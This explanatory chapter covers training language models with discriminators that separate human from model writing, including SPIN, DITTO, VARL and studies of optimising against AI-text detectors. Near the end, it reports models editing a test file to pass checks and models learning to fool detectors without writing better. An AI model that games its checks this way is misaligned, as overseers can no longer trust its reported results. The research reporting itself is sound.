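Some researchers deliberately build the kind of human detector that earlier sections treated as an accident to avoid. Model-written text has patterns that people dislike and that nobody has fully listed. A classifier can learn these patterns from examples, and a developer can then reward the policy for writing answers that the classifier labels as human-written.

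### The adversarial loop

This method comes from generative adversarial networks, a 2014 technique for generating images. It has four steps:

1. The policy answers a set of prompts.
2. A discriminator trains to separate these answers from human ones.
3. The policy trains to raise the discriminator's estimate that a person wrote its answers.
4. The policy writes new answers, and the cycle starts again.

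The last step makes the loop different from ordinary RLHF with a fixed reward model. Suppose 10% of the contractors' answers have bullet points, and the discriminator's only input is whether an answer has them. The table gives the probability that the best possible discriminator would assign to an answer being written by a human, which is also the policy's reward.

| Share of the policy's answers with bullet points | Reward with bullet points | Reward without |
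|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 0.83 | 0.48 |

A reward model that stopped training after the first row would keep pushing the rate of bullet points towards zero. If it keeps training in the loop, that pressure disappears when the rate reaches 10% and reverses below it. The same applies to every feature the discriminator can use, so in the ideal case training ends when the human and model distributions match and the discriminator can only guess.

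Real training is less stable. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained a policy against a critic that had to recognise expert answers. When the critic judged one answer at a time, its task became harder as the policy improved, and against a perfect policy its verdicts would be random. They therefore showed the critic an expert answer and a policy answer together and let it declare a tie. They also kept the policy's old answers in the critic's training data, so that it would still recognise habits the policy had dropped.

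The discriminator can have the same form as an ordinary reward model. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trains one with the Bradley–Terry loss, always labeling a large model's answer as better than that of the smaller model learning from it. This is the same fixed-source data that caused the problems described earlier, except that the smaller model's answers always come from its current version.

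### Christiano's "meeting halfway"

In the adversarial loop, only the policy adapts. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, proposes that the human adapt too. In the essay, Hugh is a person, Arthur is an AI system, and Eva is another AI system that acts as the discriminator.

Hugh and Arthur attempt the same task, and Eva guesses who did which. Arthur tries to pass as Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass as Arthur but must always complete the task. The game ends when Eva can't tell them apart, when Hugh can't complete the task while looking like Arthur, or when Arthur can't look like Hugh. Christiano assumes that Eva can learn to recognise a failed attempt, so if she can't tell the two apart, Arthur must be completing the task too.

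In the rice example, the contractor would write "three or four days" using the model's usual heading and bullet points. The correction would then differ from the draft only in the figure, so the policy's response could pass for the contractor's only if the figure were right.

The tasks this scheme can teach make up what Christiano calls the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities. This set can be smaller than the set of tasks both can do. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can cross a room, but neither can imitate how the other does it.

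Formally, Eva divides the possible ways of doing a task into those she attributes to Hugh and those she attributes to Arthur. The task is outside the intersection if she can learn a division where neither Hugh nor Arthur can learn to succeed in any of the other's ways. Otherwise, the task is inside it.

Some corrections are outside the intersection whatever style the contractor writes them in. Suppose a contractor finds storage times by phoning a food laboratory. The model could memorise the figures in its training data, but it couldn't work out the figure for a new food. The developer would have to give the model a way to look the figure up, or ask the contractor to show what can be worked out without the laboratory.

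The contractor also needs to know which cues reveal human authorship. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano describes a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the AI player can't learn to. Eva might learn the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". An AI trained to satisfy that rule would try to collect stars and score badly, even if it could otherwise play as well as the person. Christiano proposes that the human inspect Eva's rule and stop collecting stars, so that Eva learns a new one.

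A developer could do something similar by running a discriminator on each correction and showing the contractor which features marked it as human-written. OpenAI's test for traces of tampering in code came close to this, but none of the studies described here trained a model on corrections that people had disguised in this way. A contractor who copies the model's padding to disguise a correction can't teach the model to stop padding, so the approach suits factual corrections better than stylistic ones.

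### SPIN and its stopping point

The policy can also act as its own discriminator. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced a method of this kind called SPIN. In each round, the policy answers the prompts in an SFT dataset and then trains to prefer the dataset's answer *y* to its own answer *y′*:

loss = −ln σ( λ ln[ p_new(y) / p_old(y) ] − λ ln[ p_new(y′) / p_old(y′) ] )

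This is DPO's loss, with λ in place of β. The label depends only on whether a human or the model wrote the answer, as it does in a set of corrections that nobody has compared with the drafts. But after each round, the new policy replaces the frozen copy and generates the next rejected answers.

Chen and colleagues prove that this process can stop only when the policy's answers have exactly the same distribution as the dataset's. If each round reached its theoretical optimum, the new policy would follow the formula given earlier for DPO, with the dataset's answers as chosen and the old policy's as rejected.

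In the earlier example, the contractors began 2% of their answers with "Short answer" and the model began 1% of its answers that way. A single round with the constant at 0.1 could raise the model's rate to 92%. SPIN would correct this in the next round, because 92% of the rejected answers would then begin with those words.

Whether the rate settles at 2% depends on λ. In this example, each round multiplies the difference in log-odds between the model's rate and the contractors' by 1 − 1/λ. With λ at 2, the difference halves each round, and the rate goes from 1% to 1.4% to 1.7%. With λ at 0.1, the multiplier is −9, so the rate overshoots the target by more each round. Real training stops well short of the optimum in each round, which makes a small λ less dangerous than this example suggests. Chen and colleagues recommend increasing λ as the policy approaches the data.

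Four rounds of SPIN raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2. The model had already been through SFT. The first round added 2.7 points and the second 1.3, and the gains then shrank towards zero. In a separate comparison, further SFT on the original dataset added less than one point.

The target answers came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that OpenAI's models had written, although the paper describes the answers as human. The result is therefore evidence about imitating a stronger model. It contrasts with the experiment in which using DPO to train Llama to prefer GPT-4 Turbo's answers over its own made Llama worse. One possible reason is that the SPIN model had just been fine-tuned on UltraChat, so its answers were already fairly similar to the target answers.

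Later papers identify two weaknesses in SPIN. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) points out that the advantage of the dataset's answers vanishes as the policy's answers approach them. The loss then no longer depends on the policy, which makes training unstable. *FormulaSPIN* (2026), which applies SPIN to spreadsheets, notes that it penalises correct answers that differ from the reference. If the dataset has SUM(A1:A5), the policy learns to avoid A1+A2+A3+A4+A5, which gives the same result. A correct draft about rice would also count as a losing answer.

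### DITTO and personal style

Training a model to recognise an author makes more sense when the goal is to write like that author. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, which does this with fewer than ten examples.

DITTO starts with a short round of SFT on the examples. The policy then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and DITTO ranks the person's text above all of them. It also ranks answers from later versions of the policy above those from earlier versions, because it assumes the policy is improving. A few examples can produce any number of preference pairs this way. Of the pairs used for DPO, 70% compare the person's text with the latest answers, 20% compare it with older ones, and 10% compare answers from two versions of the policy.

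The researchers trained a version of Mistral 7B on seven texts by each of 20 authors. GPT-4 then compared outputs from two methods at a time and judged which sounded more like the author. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons on average, SFT 65% and SPIN 57%.

The user study is closer to human correction. Sixteen people wrote example emails, usually by editing drafts from GPT-4, and changed nearly half of the text on average. They then compared new emails without knowing which method had produced them.

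| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| SFT on the examples | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with no guidance | 27.3% |

Four example emails per person were enough to produce this result. But the participants chose emails that suited them, so a preference for their own style was part of what DITTO was meant to learn. The study doesn't show that the same training would make a model more accurate.

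DITTO keeps the same frozen copy throughout. When Shaikh and colleagues replaced it after each round, as SPIN does, the win rate in a separate test fell from 70.1% to 45.8%. They suspect overfitting, which is more likely with seven examples than with SPIN's 50,000. Generating all the rejected answers at the start, instead of updating them, lowered the rate from the same 70.1% to 57.3%.

### Rewarding human style only in correct answers

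A developer who can check correctness automatically doesn't need the discriminator to judge it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined the two signals in a method called VARL:

reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × (discriminator's probability that it is human)

A wrong answer gets no reward, however human it looks. The average reward is the share of answers that pass multiplied by the average human-likeness score of those that pass. With the best possible discriminator, that average score can't exceed 0.5, which it reaches when the human and model distributions match.

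The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B to fix bugs, using 22,000 human-written fixes to competition programs. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the model's fixes were about as small as the human ones. Reinforcement learning with only the check reached similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs despite instructions not to.

With only the discriminator as the reward, the model learned to make small edits that resembled good corrections, but it became no more accurate. Damani and colleagues argue that the discriminator would have worked as a test of correctness if correctness had been easy to learn from the examples.

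Cai and colleagues had more success without a check. Their method scored 13.7 percentage points higher on an arithmetic puzzle, and 8.2 points higher on harder maths problems, than the best alternative that also lacked a check. Their critic reasoned about a pair of answers before choosing, which may have helped it detect mistakes, whereas the VARL discriminator gave a single probability. The final answers to such problems also leave little room for differences in style. A source classifier can therefore train a model to be correct if correctness is the main difference it can detect between human and model answers.

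In VARL's second test, the human examples supplied variety. Llama-3.1-8B learned from 25,000 stories people had posted on Reddit, and the preference of a language model judge replaced the check. GPT-5.5 preferred the model's stories to human ones in 22% of comparisons, up from 2%. Training on that judge's preference alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. About 30% were overwritten, which almost never happened with the other methods.

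In the third experiment, the model could pass the check by cheating. It had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in one file and return a second file, which contained the test, unchanged. Training on the check alone led the model to edit the test, and it cheated in over 96% of cases even with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. With VARL, it cheated in about 1% of cases, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

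Cheating also increased briefly under VARL, then fell back. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that the model being trained had written the answer. Penalising that sign helped because cheating was also a fault. The example answers came from OpenAI's o4-mini, not people, and 10% of them cheated too. If most of them had, cheating would have done little to distinguish the two sources, and the discriminator probably wouldn't have penalised it.

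### Discriminators that rely on the wrong cues

Damani and colleagues showed the story discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. When they gave it the full text instead, it relied heavily on length. The policy's stories then alternated between getting longer and getting shorter, and their quality scores were lower.

Robotics researchers had seen a more severe version of this problem. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms to copy 100 human demonstrations, using a discriminator that took camera images as input. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block while two irrelevant blocks lay nearby. The discriminator learned to recognise the demonstrations perfectly by memorising the blocks' starting positions in all 100. The arm couldn't change those positions, so the reward gave it no information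 about how to lift the block.

The problem gets worse as the policy improves. Early in training, clumsy movements distinguish the robot from the person. Once the robot moves well, only irrelevant differences remain for the discriminator to use. Similarly, once a policy gives the right storage times as often as the contractors do, the only remaining difference may be that the contractors use straight quotation marks.

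A language model can learn to write straight quotation marks, which removes that cue. The block positions are more like the hidden tags that software added to some of the transcripts described earlier, because the policy can't control either.

Żołna and colleagues reduced the problem by collecting images from the start of each attempt, before the person or the robot had done anything useful. Any difference between the person's images and the robot's at that stage had to be irrelevant, so they penalised the discriminator for telling them apart. In the task with the extra blocks, the best average reward rose from about 30 to 180 out of 200. For text, a developer could try the same penalty with drafts that a contractor had reworded without changing any facts. None of the text studies described here tested this.

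When the detector stays fixed during training, a model can raise its score even more easily without improving its text. *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks et al., 2024) used existing detectors' scores to train Llama 2. The AUROC of one OpenAI detector fell from 0.84 to 0.63, but GPT-4 judged the new text more fluent than the original model's in only 52.1% of comparisons. In a separate test of a model trained against another detector, people preferred the original model's text 61% of the time.

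When the researchers let the model drift further, the first detector's AUROC fell to 0.28, meaning that the detector usually rated the model's text as more human than people's. This is the overshoot that a fixed reward model would cause in the bullet-point example. GPT-4 preferred this text in only 41.1% of comparisons. Two other detectors had been just as accurate on the 0.63 version as on the original. The model had learned to score as human on particular detectors, but its writing hadn't become more human or better in general.

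Text that a strong detector classifies as human can still have obvious faults. *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (Rosmine, 2026) describes a training method that aims to match the whole distribution of human web articles. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.018 on a measure of the distance between two collections of texts, where zero means identical, compared with 0.037 for the best SFT result. Pangram classified a sample of 100 outputs as entirely human. Yet 8.1% of the method's outputs contained non-English characters, compared with 0.1% of the human texts.

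The method is proprietary, so it isn't clear whether it uses a discriminator. Rosmine also tried TextGAIL, an existing adversarial method, which did better than SFT on outputs of 64 tokens but became unstable in training at 1,024. Long answers contain more evidence of their source, so the discriminator may have gained too large an advantage.

### When to match human writing

Matching people is the right goal when the developer wants text that a particular person or group could have written. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained models to simulate human users, which developers need for testing chatbots. A language model judged how hard it was to distinguish each reply from one the real user could have written. Rewarding replies that were hard to distinguish worked better than rewarding similarity to the user's actual reply, in both chatbot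 conversations and Reddit discussions. A user can reply to a message in many ways, and a good simulation should be able to produce any of them.

Personal emails and fiction are similar. A reader may value a distinctive voice or a wide range of stories, and there is no single correct answer.

For factual questions, a perfect imitation also copies people's mistakes. Suppose contractors give the right storage time in 97% of their answers and the policy learns to give it every time. The best discriminator would then rate a right answer as 49% likely to be human-written. It would rate a wrong answer as certainly human-written, because only people make that mistake. The loop would reward the policy for getting 3% of its answers wrong.

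Chen and colleagues accept that a fixed set of human answers limits how well SPIN can perform, and *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) extends this point to similar self-play methods. Shaikh and colleagues prove that DITTO can do better than its demonstrator, but only if the demonstrator is far enough from the best possible policy and the trained model is close enough to it. Christiano argues that the limit can also rise, because demonstrators can use AI systems to produce better examples than they could alone.

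A model's writing can win comparisons with human writing without resembling it. In Rosmine's tests, GPT-5.4 mini chose articles by four leading models over human articles in 92% to 98% of cases, although their writing was much further from the human texts than the specially trained model's was. AI judges tend to favour AI text, so the articles weren't necessarily better. But a developer who wants to win such comparisons would have little reason to make a model's writing more human.

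VARL gives wrong answers no reward, so a model can make fewer mistakes than its demonstrators while still writing like them. It needs a reliable way to check answers, which is easier to build for code than for everyday advice. For questions about leftovers, a developer could compare each figure in the answer with a food-safety table and use the discriminator only for style.
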